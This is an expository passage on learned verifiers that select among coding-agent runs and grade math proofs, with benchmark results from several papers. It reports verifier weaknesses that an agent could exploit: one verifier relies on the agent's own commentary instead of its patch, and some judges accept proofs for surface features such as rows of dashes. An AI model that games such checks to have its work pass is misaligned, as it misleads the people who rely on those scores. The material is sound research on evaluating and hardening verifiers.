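A software agent's run can contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, commands and test output, so few runs fit in one prompt. Scoring each run separately avoids this limit. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) fine-tuned a verifier to output YES after a successful run and NO after a failed one. It writes no rationale, so the probability of YES is a direct score like the one described earlier.

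Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a much stronger verifier using the same formula. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and reads up to 256,000 tokens. They trained it on about 100,000 runs, labelled by testing the resulting patches. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two Qwen agents with 32 runs per task.

| Selection rule | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
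|---|---|---|
| A single run | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Generated tests, Agentless method | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| Generated tests, DeepSWE method | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0 | 74.6 |

SWE-RM gained 52 and 38 tasks over a single run. With the stronger agent, two of the other rules did worse than a single run. Ranking by the number of tests passed leaves ties, and the tests may be wrong.

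The verifier needed a lot of training data. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single failed run with a very high score can be selected over the correct ones. It also needed a long context. Limited to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the stronger agent's runs, and accuracy was 67.4%, barely above that of a single run.

Shum and colleagues also found two verifiers that improved accuracy by almost the same amount when used for selection, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One had an AUROC 0.095 higher and was three times better calibrated. Its scores separated successes from failures well enough to set a cut-off, while the other's scores for successes and failures overlapped. A verifier can therefore be good enough for ranking but still make a poor filter.

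The agent's own commentary can also mislead this kind of verifier. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that its verifier relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts instead of the patch. In one failed run that the verifier judged successful, its attention was highest on the agent's thoughts. Attention is only a rough guide to what affects an output, but a test that varied whether the verifier saw the patch supported the same conclusion.

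Reasoning before the verdict may help. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons first raised accuracy from 55.0% with one run to 68.2% with eight. Two older verifiers that scored runs directly by the probability of YES reached 59.4% and 59.6%, though they also differed in training, and one was less than half the size. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier to write an analysis along with its label. Its accuracy on individual runs rose from 57% to 66% with supervised training and to 78% with reinforcement learning.

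Some agents combine filtering with ranking. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a verifier scores every run and keeps the higher-scoring half. Existing tests and then model-written tests remove more runs, and the verifier's score decides among the rest. For 16 runs by the agent DeepSWE-Preview, the workflow used about 1.04 million tokens per task, more than the 850,000 needed to generate the runs.

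Han and colleagues replaced the first scoring step with a filter that reuses the agent model's internal activations. It favours runs whose activations resemble those of past successes more than those of past failures. With this filter, verification took 392,000 tokens, and the system solved 60.1% of the tasks instead of 59.3%, a difference of four tasks. With another agent, the filter reached 47.7%, two percentage points below the best conventional verifier.

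### Repeated verdicts on proofs

The proof verifier in Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2*, writes an analysis and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier was first rewarded for scores close to those of human experts, so it could give a flawed proof the right score and still invent the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score. After its rating was added to the reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also assigned these quality scores, so they are not independent evidence.

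For the hardest problems, one model both writes and checks the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. It then ranks the proofs by average score and rewrites the best ones in response to the faults it found. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

Unanimity makes more sense here as a stopping rule than as a filter. If a valid proof passed each independent check 99% of the time, it would pass all 64 only 53% of the time. With a stopping rule, a false rejection adds another round of work but doesn't eliminate the proof.

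Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Much of the success may come from rewriting, so the results don't measure how well average scores work for choosing among existing proofs. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for the system.

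Repeating the check won't catch a flaw that the verifier always misses. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All the proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgements didn't fix the problem, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

Varying the verification prompt may help more than repeating the same one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) collects 12 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b and accepts a proof if at least eight are positive. Five of the 12 come from one general prompt and seven from specialised prompts, such as checking how the proof uses theorems or grading it as an adversary. Such ensembles matched GPT-5.2, but on the same proofs used to tune them, which favours the ensembles.

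Newer models still miss many errors. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.0. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 94.0% and 51.0%, a ratio of 1.8. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for a reason that matched the experts' reason. A rejection for the wrong reason still removes a bad proof from the batch, but a system that uses the reason to rewrite the proof would try to fix the wrong thing.

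Some verifiers may respond more to style than to mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule that predicts "correct" only if the proof contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". On one set of graded proofs, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote better proofs happened to separate sections with dashes.

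They also trained Qwen3-30B as a proof judge with reinforcement learning. On a different set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60% to 63%, while the share of correct solutions that were accepted fell from 67% to 17%. They suspect the judge had mainly learned to spot proofs that looked incomplete.
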